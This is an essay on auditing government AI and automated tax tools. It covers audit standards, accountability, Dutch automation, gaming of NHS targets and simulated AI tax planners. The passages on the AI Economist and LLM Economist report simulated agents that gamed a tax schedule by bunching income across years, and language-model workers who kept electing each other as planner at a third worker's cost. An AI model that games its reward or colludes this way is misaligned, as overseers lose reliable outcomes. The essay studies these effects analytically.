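# Audits of government AI and the limits of control over automated tax tools

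## Automated government decisions and what an audit checks

An audit of government AI is a structured check of an automated system, or of the office that runs it, against a stated standard. Tax authorities use such systems to choose which returns to examine, calculate what people owe and send demands for payment. Benefit agencies use them to score claims for likely error or fraud. Many people also say "tax audit" when a tax authority checks one taxpayer's return, but that is a tax examination, which checks the taxpayer rather than the government.

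### One tax return

A self-employed electrician might file her yearly tax return online, using software that subtracts her expenses and allowances from her income and applies the rates in the statute. Anyone with the statute could redo the calculation by hand. In some countries, taxpayers have little left to do themselves. Mökander and Schroeder (2024) observe in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* that most Swedes need only a click on a phone to file.

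A risk model then scores the return. Such models rank returns, or people, by how likely error or fraud is, so that staff can check the highest scores. The electrician claims more for her van than most people in her trade, so her score is high and an examiner opens the file. An auditor cannot check this choice by hand, because the statute that fixes her tax does not list the returns an official should open.

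Months later, another program compares the interest she declared with the figure from her bank, finds a difference, works out the tax on it and issues a demand. If no official reads the demand before it goes out, the electrician is the first person to check it.

Mistakes at these points differ in how easily outsiders can notice them. A wrong calculation affects everyone in the same position, and an accountant will probably notice it eventually. A skewed score may never be discovered, because people may never learn that they were scored. A wrong demand reaches the taxpayer by post, with a deadline.

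A few lines of ordinary code can issue many wrong demands without any machine learning, so auditors include simpler systems in their scope. The Netherlands Court of Audit's 2021 framework for algorithms covers both rule-based and learning systems, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. The *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024) from the EDPB, the board that joins the EU's data protection authorities, also covers systems that run on "classic computing".

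### Automating a policy and optimising one

If parliament taxes income above 10,000 at 20 per cent, the tax on an income of 30,000 is 0.20 × (30,000 − 10,000) = 4,000. Software that does this calculation for five million people automates the policy by carrying out what people have already decided.

Optimisation leaves the 0.20 and the 10,000 for the system to set. Ministers would instead write an objective function, a formula for the system to maximise or minimise. It might be the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everybody has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. Ministers would specify which numbers the system may change, and the system would search for the combination that scores best. If it settles on 23 per cent, parliament will have chosen the formula but not that figure. Anything left out of the formula and its constraints has no effect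 on the search.

In *Rule by Automation*, which Mökander and Schroeder discuss, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) defend automation on the same grounds as the rule of law. They argue that officials who deal with the public have always had some discretion, and that software which removes it also frees citizens from depending on an official's arbitrary will. Optimisation needs a different defence because the software also produces the rule.

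Mökander and Schroeder warn against making too much of the distinction, and the electrician's return shows why. Parliament set her tax rate, but it may well not have set the scoring rule that selected her return for examination. If the risk model learned from past cases, its developers chose what to predict, and an optimisation process found the weights that predict it best. A model that predicts the chance of any error will select different people from one that predicts how much money an examination will recover. So a tax office may believe it is only automating the tax code when its policy on whom to examine comes from an optimisation.

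### Evidence against a standard

*Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (INTOSAI, 2019) provides the definition of auditing that public auditors usually use. INTOSAI is the international organisation of supreme audit institutions, which are countries' independent public auditors, such as the US Government Accountability Office. The document defines auditing as systematically and objectively obtaining and evaluating evidence to determine whether actual conditions match established criteria. These criteria are benchmarks that may come from laws, standards or good practice.

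An auditor can check the electrician's tax bill against the statute, but it is much less clear what benchmark applies to her score. A fair model might be one that is wrong equally often about electricians and dentists, or one that sends examiners to each trade in proportion to the tax that goes missing there. *Auditing large language models* (2023) makes the general point that some formal definitions of fairness exclude one another, and that ranking them is a question of values. An auditor can apply a standard once somebody has picked it. For cases where nobody has, the paper describes a risk audit, an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what might go wrong, as distinct from a compliance audit against fixed rules.

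A clean audit result also guarantees less than it may seem to. INTOSAI distinguishes reasonable assurance, where the auditor states positively that the subject meets the criteria, from limited assurance, where the auditor reports only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise. INTOSAI adds that no audit can give absolute assurance.

### Governance, model and effects

*Auditing large language models* divides the work into audits of the organisation, of the model, and of the applications that people build on the model. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) applies the same division to generative systems in general. The division also suits the risk models that tax offices use, although neither paper is about tax offices. Because a risk model has one purpose, where a language model has many, the application audit can directly examine how the system affects people.

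A governance audit examines the office that uses the model, drawing on interviews and on documents such as contracts, design decisions, test reports and records of who approved what. The auditor would ask who decided that the electrician's risk model was ready for use and who has the authority to switch it off. The answers can be unclear. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from Britain's National Audit Office, warns that the people who develop a model almost never own it within the decision process, and that the owners may not communicate what they need.

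For EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), twelve supreme audit institutions, led by Israel's, used more than 92 questions to compare how well their governments had prepared for AI. Every country reported a body responsible for oversight. Only about half reported published guidelines, and ethical commitments were often general principles with no consistent way to test them. These findings are useful, but a government could answer every question well while its risk model selected the wrong taxpayers for examination, because paperwork records what an office intended and approved, not how its model behaves.

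To see how a system behaves, an auditor has to look inside it. For a rule-based system this means reading the source code, while a learning system requires the training data, the design choices, the test results and ideally the model itself, so that the auditor can test it with made-up returns. For example, the auditor can change the trade on a return from electrician to dentist, leave every other line alone, and see whether the score changes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes that access to code can also reveal the objective a system optimises, which would show whether the developers built this one to find errors or to find extra revenue. The National Audit Office reports that developers often concentrate on a numerical performance measure and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness.

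A model audit covers the process only up to the score, so it cannot show whether examiners treat a high score as a reason to look more closely at a return or as proof that the return is wrong. It also cannot easily show which incorrect returns the model misses, because there is no record of whether an unexamined return was wrong. The EDPB checklist notes that an end-to-end audit may find that a model is harmful even if it had excellent accuracy in development.

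An audit of effects starts from outcomes, such as whose returns staff examined, how many of those examinations found nothing, and how many demands failed on appeal. An auditor with the case records can break these outcomes down by income, region or family status without reading the code. Outsiders can sometimes do this too, and *Auditing large language models* uses the term "adversarial audit" for work by independent people with no privileged access.

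An audit of outcomes can count harm only after it has happened. Outcomes also show a pattern without its cause. If small traders face twice as many examinations as salaried staff, the figures alone do not show whether the model, the data or a manager's instruction is responsible. If an office does not record a trait such as ethnicity, the auditor cannot use its records to compare outcomes by that trait. The records also do not distinguish people who paid a wrong demand without disputing it from people who owed the money.

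All three kinds of audit become outdated, because an office can retrain a model the week after the auditors leave. *Auditing large language models* therefore argues for continuous monitoring as well as one-off checks. Public auditors have moved towards combining all three kinds. The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*, developed jointly with the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands, covers governance, data, model development, live operation and the control of later changes.

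### Where an audit stops short of accountability

If the auditors find that the risk model singles out small traders for no good reason, what happens next depends on something outside the audit.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences, which some scholars do not, because without it the actor is merely handing over information.

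On this definition, an audit supplies at most explanation and judgement. The auditor can get an explanation from the tax office and judge it inadequate. As Bovens notes, audit offices can usually suggest improvements but not enforce them, so parliament has to press the minister, who has to press the agency. There is a partial exception in some countries where, according to INTOSAI, the supreme audit institution is itself a court whose judges have authority over the officials in charge of public money. Even there, the audit only supplies the grounds for the court to use its power to impose consequences.

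Publicity can be a consequence, and Bovens counts a ruined public image among the informal ones. But a scathing report hurts only if journalists and members of parliament pick it up, and an auditor cannot order them to. British regulators seem to have noticed this gap. *Algorithmic audit*, from the DRCF, their joint forum on digital regulation, suggests that regulators make sure action follows when an audit identifies harm, using their own enforcement powers if necessary.

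Explanations can also fail. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a public servant who ranks job applicants with software that does not suit the post. She does not know this because nobody trained her properly, so the reasons she gives are truthful but do not justify her ranking. An examiner who opened the electrician's file because of a number on a screen could be in the same position. If a private firm wrote the software, the people who do know the reasons may not have to answer to the public.

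Loi and Spielkamp distinguish direct public accountability, where the office discloses its workings to the public, from indirect public accountability, where auditors see what the public may not and exercise control on its behalf. A tax office has fair reasons to favour auditors. Tax cheats would learn from a published risk model how to keep their scores down, and the data behind the model concern other taxpayers. Indirect accountability requires that auditors have a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, that someone, such as a court, can punish a refusal or a lie, and that the auditors themselves answer to the public. Loi and Spielkamp concede that financial auditing, on which they model this approach, often fails, "sometimes spectacularly".

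Public disclosure has the opposite problem. Bovens argues that transparency alone does not amount to accountability, because no particular forum has to examine what an office publishes. Loi and Spielkamp accept that public attention may reach only the few cases that attract media coverage. They still defend openness because citizens of a democracy are entitled to hold officials to account, whether or not anything improves as a result. This is a good argument for that right, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will find the fault in the risk model.

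### From village quotas to calculable tax

The electrician can demand a reason for her tax bill because it is based on a rule. Such rules hardly existed for much of history. According to Mökander and Schroeder, medieval rulers lacked the information and staff to tax households directly. Towns and villages owed collective quotas, often in goods rather than money. Custom or rule of thumb set the amounts, and local nobles ran the collection. Under the pressure of war with one another, modern states replaced this system with explicit, calculable rules that officials can apply to a whole population.

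The German sociologist Max Weber saw the change as part of a much wider one, which he called rationalisation, in which calculable, impersonal rules replace custom and personal judgement. At its core is instrumental rationality, which means choosing the most efficient means to a given end. Weber thought that taxation and bureaucracy reinforced each other, since collecting tax well takes a large organisation and a large organisation needs the tax. He recognised the gains in equal treatment and efficiency, but he also feared an "iron cage" of structures that leave individuals little freedom. Mökander and Schroeder think one need not fully share this fear, because a bureaucracy that works well can also leave people alone to live their lives.

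Tax software and its audits mostly continue this history. An auditor takes the criteria as given and checks how well practice matches them. Even a performance audit, which INTOSAI defines as a test of economy, efficiency and effectiveness, mostly measures how well a programme serves its purpose. If parliament passes a harsh rule and the software applies it without error, an auditor who checks the software against the rule will find nothing wrong. Mökander and Schroeder therefore separate the harms of systems that fail from the harms of systems that work "too well". They agree that independent audits can help with the first, but suspect that more control of the same kind can make the second worse.

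## What rules, targets and audits did to public offices before AI

### Student grants and speeding fines in the Netherlands

Until the mid-1960s, officials at the Dutch State Student Grants Department decided largely on their own judgement who got a grant and how much. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes officials who knew most of their applicants and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. If a student's parents ran a small shop and kept poor accounts, the official estimated their income. Officials could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

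The department first used computers to store records and print letters. Each step it automated forced it to standardise the step before. A program that prints decisions needs a fixed list of possible decisions, and that list requires a fixed set of facts for sorting applicants. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 statute set out the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected. Since a reorganisation around 1996, students have increasingly entered their own data, and the system can take income figures from the tax authority.

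Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could ask why the driver had been speeding. A new system then moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law. Cameras photographed number plates, and a central collection agency's computers sent out fixed fines. Drivers who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing could no longer get a reduction. They could still appeal to the prosecutor, though few did, and at first the penalty notice did not give the agency's telephone number.

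Bovens and Zouridis call the older offices street-level bureaucracies, political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for those whose employees deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion. In the system-level bureaucracies that replaced them, staff build and maintain the software and nobody handles individual cases. Discretion moved to system designers, lawyers and IT staff, who decided once for everyone what the vague words in a statute meant. For example, a caseworker who misread the student grant rules on travel expenses would have affected only his own applicants, but the software applied one reading to everyone, and an administrative court later rejected that reading.

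The change also had benefits. A computer's decision is not affected by whether someone came by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that decisions were legally much sounder when an expert system supported them fully. Most of the errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily.

Bovens and Zouridis counter that rigid rules can also be arbitrary, because they ignore circumstances that matter to justice in the individual case. They do not count how many people lost an exception they deserved or how many escaped a prejudiced official, so we cannot tell from their article which group was larger. The loss of exceptions cannot be attributed to computers alone, because changes in the law also removed them. They think software and detailed law reinforced each other. They limit their argument to large offices that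 apply if-then rules to thousands of cases, which describes much of a tax office's work.

Their remedies include a review, perhaps by the national audit office, of how designers turn statutes into code, and public access to the resulting decision trees. Either might have caught the error about travel expenses, but neither would have helped the driver with the missing sign, because his fine was legally correct. For cases like his, they propose hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the rule when the result is plainly unjust.

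### Targets for English hospitals and ambulances

The Dutch cases provide few numbers, but many more are available for the English National Health Service (NHS) of the early 2000s, because the government tried to manage it through numerical targets. From 2001 the Department of Health published a star rating for each NHS trust, a local body that runs services such as hospitals or ambulances. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target into a single score, and managers of trusts that did badly risked their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this "targets and terror" and compare the reported results with what inspectors, auditors and patients found.

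From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. After the target became a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent.

Trusts supplied much of the data used to rate them. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. The number of calls normally falls unevenly but gradually as response times get longer, but some trusts had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had changed times just above that limit to just below it. Even unaltered figures were hard to compare, because some trusts classed fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50 per cent, and the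 rules did not make clear when the clock started.

The target for accident and emergency departments was a maximum stay of four hours. The National Audit Office found that 23 per cent of patients stayed longer in 2002, but only 5.3 per cent did in April to June 2004, although more people were using the service. Officially, 96 per cent of patients stayed no more than four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said they had. Surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, found that many hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours of entry, which kept those ambulances from other emergencies.

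The government set a maximum wait of 12 months by March 2003, and nine months a year later, for planned admissions such as hip replacements. The Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending in England, made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002. It found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 trusts and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. A year earlier, the National Audit Office had found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. At three of the nine, this had gone on for about three years or more, so the cheating began before star ratings existed, though the ratings may have encouraged it.

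In the worst case of harm that Bevan and Hood report, one large hospital met its target for new eye appointments without needing to falsify any figures. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to a parliamentary committee, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

Economists had observed three kinds of gaming in the Soviet Union. Factory managers held back output so that planners would not raise next year's target. Producers who exceeded a standard had reason to slip back to it, and producers neglected whatever the plan did not measure. *Gaming in targetworld* (Hood, 2006), which draws on documents and interviews with senior officials, suggests that all three appeared in British public services under targets.

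### How much of the improvement was real

Defenders of targets can compare England with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had similar health services but no star ratings and no direct sanctions tied to performance. At the end of March 2003, virtually nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission, according to the official figures. The share of those on the lists who were waiting that long was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. The writer Nicholas Timmins had no doubt that the approach worked and that English waits fell "sharply and steadily", as quoted on a page about the influence of Bevan's research from the LSE, Bevan's university.

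I find it hard to explain a gap of that size by cheating alone.

The Audit Commission found deliberate misreporting at three of 41 trusts, although its spot checks were no substitute for a systematic audit. In patient surveys, the share of emergency patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69 per cent in 2002–03 to 77 per cent in 2004–05. If the two surveys are comparable, patients noticed an improvement, but a smaller one than the official figures suggest.

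The figures also exposed poor service. When a ministry publishes that an ambulance service reaches only 40 per cent of the most urgent calls in time, its managers have to explain why. But the star ratings exposed problems only in the areas they covered. Bevan and Hood cite a 2004 study by Rowan and colleagues that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. They also point out that deaths like those at a children's heart unit in Bristol, which had very high death rates in the 1990s, would not have damaged a hospital's rating.

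English patients probably waited less for the services that had targets. We can't tell whether their care improved overall, because nobody measured what hospitals gave up in exchange. Bevan and Hood blame this partly on an "audit hole". The NHS had many inspectors and auditors, but none systematically audited the data behind the ratings, and ministers who wanted good results had little reason to ask for such audits. They propose independent audits of performance data, some randomness in what inspectors check, and more visits in person, partly because staff often tip off inspectors who visit.

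### Decoupling, and work arranged for the auditor

Sociologists explained the gap between records and work long before star ratings. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their procedures because outsiders regard them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. The right plans and committees make an office look legitimate, which protects its funding. When the procedures get in the way, the office keeps them for show and does the work differently. They called this decoupling, and it need not involve lying. A tax office could publish a fairness policy because parliament expects one, while its examiners went on choosing files as before.

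Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, applied the idea to audit in *The Audit Society* (1997). He described two ways audit can go wrong inside an organisation. In decoupling, a special unit or a layer of paperwork satisfies the auditors and shields the rest of the office from them. In what he called colonisation, the auditors' requirements spread into the work itself, and staff reshape it to produce evidence an auditor can check.

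NHS targets, though not audits, produced something close to both decoupling and colonisation. Correcting a response time is decoupling, because the record changed but the ambulance arrived no sooner. The eye clinic is closer to colonisation, because staff rearranged their patients' care around the target. An auditor can detect decoupling by comparing the records with another source, such as a patient survey. Colonisation is harder to detect because the records are true, so the auditor has to look for work that staff have stopped doing.

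Power also observed that auditors increasingly check an organisation's own systems of control instead of its work. This is cheaper, but it makes decoupling easier. Neither Power nor Meyer and Rowan measured how often any of this happens, but they explain what an auditor should look for.

### Thirty years of British reform

Targets were part of a series of reforms that brought business methods into government, including outsourcing, performance-related pay and new computer systems. Scholars call these reforms New Public Management, and Britain was a leading example. *A Government that Worked Better and Cost Less?* (Hood and Dixon, 2015) tested their central promise, better government at lower cost, against British records from about 1980 to 2010.

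Tax offices made some of the bolder promises of savings from IT. In the mid-1980s the Inland Revenue, which then collected Britain's direct taxes, said that a new computer system for deducting tax from wages would bring large administrative savings. In the late 1990s it expected to cut unit costs by 15 to 20 per cent over ten years by outsourcing all its IT.

The running costs of central government's civil departments rose by about two-fifths after inflation over the three decades. The civil service lost a third of its staff over the same period, while the total pay bill stayed roughly the same, according to Hood and Dixon's summary for the LSE politics blog. The increase in running costs came from other items, such as consultants and IT. These totals cover government as a whole, so they do not show whether any particular tax computer paid for itself.

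To judge whether government worked better, Hood and Dixon counted formal complaints and legal challenges, reasoning that careless or inconsistent decisions provoke more of both. Complaints to ombudsmen soared, especially in the 1990s. Legal challenges roughly doubled between the 1980s and the 1990s. After that, immigration cases kept climbing steeply, while other cases were fairly stable. The rise is much smaller when counting only cases that were upheld or got past the first stage. In an article for Democratic Audit, Dixon found no evidence of an explosion of judicial challenges to central departments. People may also complain more because complaining has become easier or they expect more, so the counts are weaker evidence than the costs.

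The cost figures are enough to reject the claim that these reforms made central government cheaper to run in absolute terms. They do not show that the reforms made it more expensive, because there is no Britain without the reforms to compare it with. Pemberton (2017), reviewing the book in *The New Public Management*, calls its conclusions devastating but says that extending them will take difficult comparisons. Even within Britain, comparing costs was laborious because successive reorganisations changed the categories in the accounts. Hood and Dixon complain that even experts sometimes could not tell whether running costs had changed or officials had merely reclassified them.

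### Why public auditors were slow to adopt digital methods

Bad records have also held back the auditors. Ferry, Midgley and Ahrens (2025), in *Auditing, the State and Democracy in a “New” Machine Age of Digitalization*, asked why public auditors had made only gradual use of tools that seem well suited to their work. In 2021 and 2022 they interviewed 28 current or former staff of Britain's National Audit Office and two parliamentary officials. Other researchers had singled out the office as a digital innovator, so its difficulties are unlikely to be unusual. One of the three authors had worked there until 2021, which helped with access but makes the study less independent.

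Audit software was useful where it worked. It can go through every transaction in a set of accounts, whereas auditors used to test a sample, and it can flag oddities such as entries made at a weekend. One interviewee did not believe that anyone could audit an organisation with 60 million transactions without it.

But many staff did not know what the software could do for them. One interviewee recalled a lead auditor in tears because managers had insisted on a system that would not work. Specialists left when senior support faded. The savings were also uncertain. The office told MPs in 2016 that using more technology would help it save £4 million, but one interviewee said a later push for consistency had made efficiency "much worse".

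Other obstacles lay outside the audit office. The office's head told MPs in 2017 that the basic data in parts of the public sector were not good enough for large-scale analysis, and interviewees described departments that had chaotic ledgers and did not understand their own systems. Auditing in real time would probably mean running the auditors' software on departments' computers, and one interviewee expected departments to worry about the security of this. They had some reason to worry, because data on child benefit claimants had gone missing in the 2000s on the way from the tax authority to the auditors.

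Law and custom slowed change further. Statute sets the main kinds of audit the office performs, and one interviewee said that the financial audit regulator had a problem with artificial intelligence. The office has built interactive tools that let people explore its data, but the House of Commons accepts formal reports only as PDF files.

Ferry and colleagues cite similar findings from elsewhere. Otia and Bracci (2022) suggested that supreme audit institutions often lack a suitable digital strategy, and Volodina and Grossi (2024) found staff at Norway's audit office divided between hope and fear. Most of this research covers auditors' own tools, not their audits of other offices' AI. The British interviews are now four or five years old, so auditors' skills may have improved since. Their dependence on other departments is harder to fix, because auditors who cannot get a clean ledger from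 a department will probably struggle to get the training data and test results for its risk model.

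## Tax schedules designed by machine learning

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) uses software to design a tax schedule, whereas people wrote the Dutch grant rules and the English hospital targets. The system sets income tax rates in a small simulated economy, tracks how the simulated workers respond, and adjusts the rates to raise a measure of social welfare. The researchers, most of them at the software company Salesforce, chose the welfare measure but not the rates.

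### A simulated economy with four workers

Zheng and colleagues call their economy Gather-Trade-Build. Four workers, or ten in a larger version, move around a grid and collect wood and stone. A house takes one unit of each and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's fixed skill. Workers can also sell wood and stone to one another. A division of labour emerged without being programmed, in which the least skilled builders gather and sell materials and the most skilled buy them and build.

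Each worker tries to maximise its utility over the whole run:

utility = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

Here C is the worker's coins after tax and L is the effort it has spent. The constant η, set at 0.23, makes each extra coin worth less than the one before. Ten more coins add about 5.4 to the utility of a worker who has 10, but only about 3.4 to that of a worker who has 100.

Suppose the worker with 100 coins can build a house that pays 10. Building costs 2.1 in effort and gathering the materials another 0.42, before any walking, so the house is worth building. If a tax takes half the payment, the worker keeps 5 coins and gets back another 1.25 when the government divides the revenue among the four workers. Those 6.25 coins are worth about 2.2, which is less than the effort, so the worker doesn't build the house and there is no revenue to share. Economists who study optimal taxation try to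 find rates that help poorer people without discouraging too much work of this kind.

A run lasts 10 tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, a second piece of software, the planner, sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, which applies only to income within that bracket. Rates can run from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5, which allows about 1.8 billion different schedules. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and pays it out in equal shares. The planner has data on prices and on what each worker owns, but not on skill, just as a real tax authority knows what people earn but not what they could earn.

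The planner's reward at each step is the change in social welfare, written swf, since the step before. Its task is to find the way of setting taxes that makes the expected sum of these rewards as large as possible:

maximise E[ Σ γ^t × (swf_t − swf_(t−1)) + swf_0 ]

The term swf_0 is welfare at the start. The discount factor γ is 0.998, so later gains count slightly less than earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues tried two definitions of welfare. The first, which they call utilitarian, is a weighted sum of the workers' utilities. The weights are inversely proportional to income, so a worker with a quarter of another's income counts four times as much. The second multiplies equality by productivity.

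### Equality times productivity

Productivity here means the total number of coins that the workers hold. For N workers, equality is

equality = 1 − Gini × N/(N − 1)

The factor N/(N − 1) stretches the scale to run from 0, when one worker holds everything, to 1, when all workers hold the same amount.

Suppose four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins. The Gini coefficient is 0.25, so equality is 1 − 0.25 × 4/3, or 0.667. Multiplying equality by the total of 100 coins gives the economy a score of 66.7. Then the planner raises taxes, the better-paid workers build less, and the four end up with 15, 20, 25 and 30 coins. The total falls to 90, but equality rises to 0.815 and the score to 73.3, so the planner would keep the higher taxes.

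Many voters might agree with that choice. But the planner would also rank an economy in which all four workers have 17 coins above the original, because it scores 68, even though three of the four would be poorer and total output would be almost a third lower. Because the formula multiplies equality by output, a 1 per cent rise in equality makes up for a fall of about 1 per cent in output. The choice of formula therefore settles how much output a country should give up for equality, which is a political question.

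### Training workers and planner together

The workers and the planner both use reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high ones. Training both at once is hard because a new tax schedule changes what the workers should do, and what they do changes which schedule is best. Early in training, the workers act almost at random. If effort carries a large penalty and taxes are high at that point, nearly everything they try lowers their reward, and they may learn to do nothing.

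Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the system in stages. The workers first practised without taxes, while the penalty for effort rose gradually. Taxes were then introduced, with a maximum rate that started at 10 per cent and gradually increased. At first the planner set rates almost at random, so that the workers learned to respond to many different schedules. It then focused on optimising the rates, in a phase that lasted a billion steps.

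The researchers first tested the method on a simpler economy, in which 100 workers each choose their hours once and do not trade. A formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001 gives the best tax rates for this kind of economy. The planner did not have the formula but arrived at nearly the same tax schedule and level of welfare. This is good evidence that the training works, at least where the economy is simple enough for theory to solve.

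### What the planner achieved

Gather-Trade-Build has no known best tax schedule, so Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three alternatives: no tax, a version of the 2018 US federal schedule, and rates from Saez's formula. With four workers, the learned schedule beat the Saez rates by over 8 per cent on utilitarian welfare and by over 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the margins were 2 per cent and 8.6 per cent.

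The planner also came first on four other maps, where water cut some workers off from the wood. On one of these maps, its lead over the US schedule on equality times productivity was not statistically significant. The US schedule often did better than the Saez rates on that measure, especially with ten workers, so comparing the planner only with the Saez rates can overstate its lead over the best ordinary alternative.

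In the four-worker economy, the planner set the highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets immediately below and above. This schedule is neither progressive (rates rise with income) nor regressive (rates fall with income).

Under the learned schedule, high earners found they could save tax by moving income from one year to another. Suppose, with made-up rates, that the first 40 coins of income are tax-free, the part between 40 and 160 is taxed at 50 per cent, and the rest at 10 per cent. A worker who earns 150 in each of two years pays 55 twice, or 110. If the same worker earns 300 in one year and nothing in the next, the bill is 60 plus 14, or 74. Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under the US schedule, where bunching income pushes more of it into brackets with higher rates. The planner's welfare figures already include the effects of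 the gaming, because the workers were doing it during training. The figures don't include the effects of anything the simulation leaves out, such as workers hiding income, emigrating or hiring an accountant.

An earlier paper with the same main title, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), also tested a learned schedule on people. It reported a 16 per cent improvement over Saez in the balance of equality and productivity among simulated workers. The team then ran experiments with paid participants on MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for money. To the method's credit, the schedule still worked with people without any retraining, and it did better than the Saez rates on welfare weighted towards low earners. But the two struck about the same balance of equality and productivity, so most or all of the 16 per cent improvement was lost.

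### The Saez formula depends on one uncertain number

Saez's formula gives the marginal rate at each level of income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight that the government puts on people above that income, compared with the average person. If the government places little value on giving the rich another coin, G is low and the rate is higher. The shape of the income distribution is described by a, which is small when there is a lot of income far above that point. The elasticity of income, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. If people respond strongly to tax, e is large and the best rate is lower.

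A ministry can calculate a from income records, and G from the same records once ministers have decided whom they want to favour. But it has to estimate the elasticity, e, and estimates can vary a great deal. Zheng and colleagues first used a standard technique. They ran their four-worker economy under a range of flat taxes and fitted a line through the results, which gave an elasticity of about 0.87. Then they tried many different values in the formula, ran the economy under the resulting taxes, and found that a value of about 3 produced the most welfare.

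If G is 0.2 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 0.8/(0.8 + 1.74), or 31 per cent, while an elasticity of 3 gives 0.8/(0.8 + 6), or 12 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the formula's assumption that one person's response to tax does not affect anyone else. In their economy, when the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rises, the best builder buys less wood and stone. The price of these materials then falls, and the two least skilled workers earn less, although their incomes are far from that bracket. The formula omits this harm, but too high a value of e lowers the rates, which may partly compensate.

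The leads of 8 and 12 per cent are over the Saez rates with the best value of e, so Zheng and colleagues did not get them by weakening the formula. But a finance ministry can't rerun its country dozens of times to find the best elasticity, so it would have to use something like the 0.87. If its auditors checked the elasticity by the standard technique, they would approve 0.87 and reject 3, leaving the country with the worse tax.

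### Language models as workers and planners

Later researchers replaced the trained workers with language models. *LLM Economist* (2025), by Karten, Li and colleagues, uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to play 100 workers. Each worker has an age, an occupation and opinions about tax, and chooses how many hours to work each week. Incomes and demographic details are drawn from US census data. The same model also plays the planner, which receives a summary of incomes and earlier results and can change the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points. The planner learns the task only from the record of past attempts in its prompt.

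Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract that the planner improves welfare relative to Saez, but in their detailed results it falls 10 to 35 per cent short of the Saez optimum. In the test with seven brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent over US rates, compared with 114 per cent for the schedule labelled "Saez". That label is doubtful because they found the schedule by varying the tax rates and keeping the best result, not by applying Saez's formula.

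The gains of 93 per cent are not directly comparable with the 8 per cent in *The AI Economist*, because the two papers measure different things. In the seven-bracket test, a worker loses utility whenever the language model judges that the worker would be dissatisfied with the taxes, and a mismatch of a single bracket halves utility. Some of the 93 per cent gain may therefore reflect the model's judgments about how workers feel about their taxes.

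Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into the job, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, simulated 50 households over 120 months, again with language models as both taxpayers and planner. They report that their planner scored higher on equality times productivity than the Saez rates, the US schedule or no tax, especially in the later months. The comparison with Saez may be flawed. The paper's appendix gives the usual formula for top earners, but its formula for everyone else raises the tax rate as people become more sensitive to tax, when it should lower it. If the software uses that formula, the planner was compared with incorrect Saez rates.

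The paper's definition of equality also differs slightly from that of Zheng and colleagues. With 50 households, perfect equality scores 0.98 instead of 1.

The simulations also give opposite results on how taxes affect productivity. In *The AI Economist*, the economy without taxes always has the highest productivity, because workers keep everything they earn, while in *TaxAgent* it has the lowest. Wang and colleagues take their result as a sign that their simulation is more realistic than traditional models, but each team's result may follow from how it built its economy. Neither paper can settle this, because neither compares its simulation with what happened after a real tax change.

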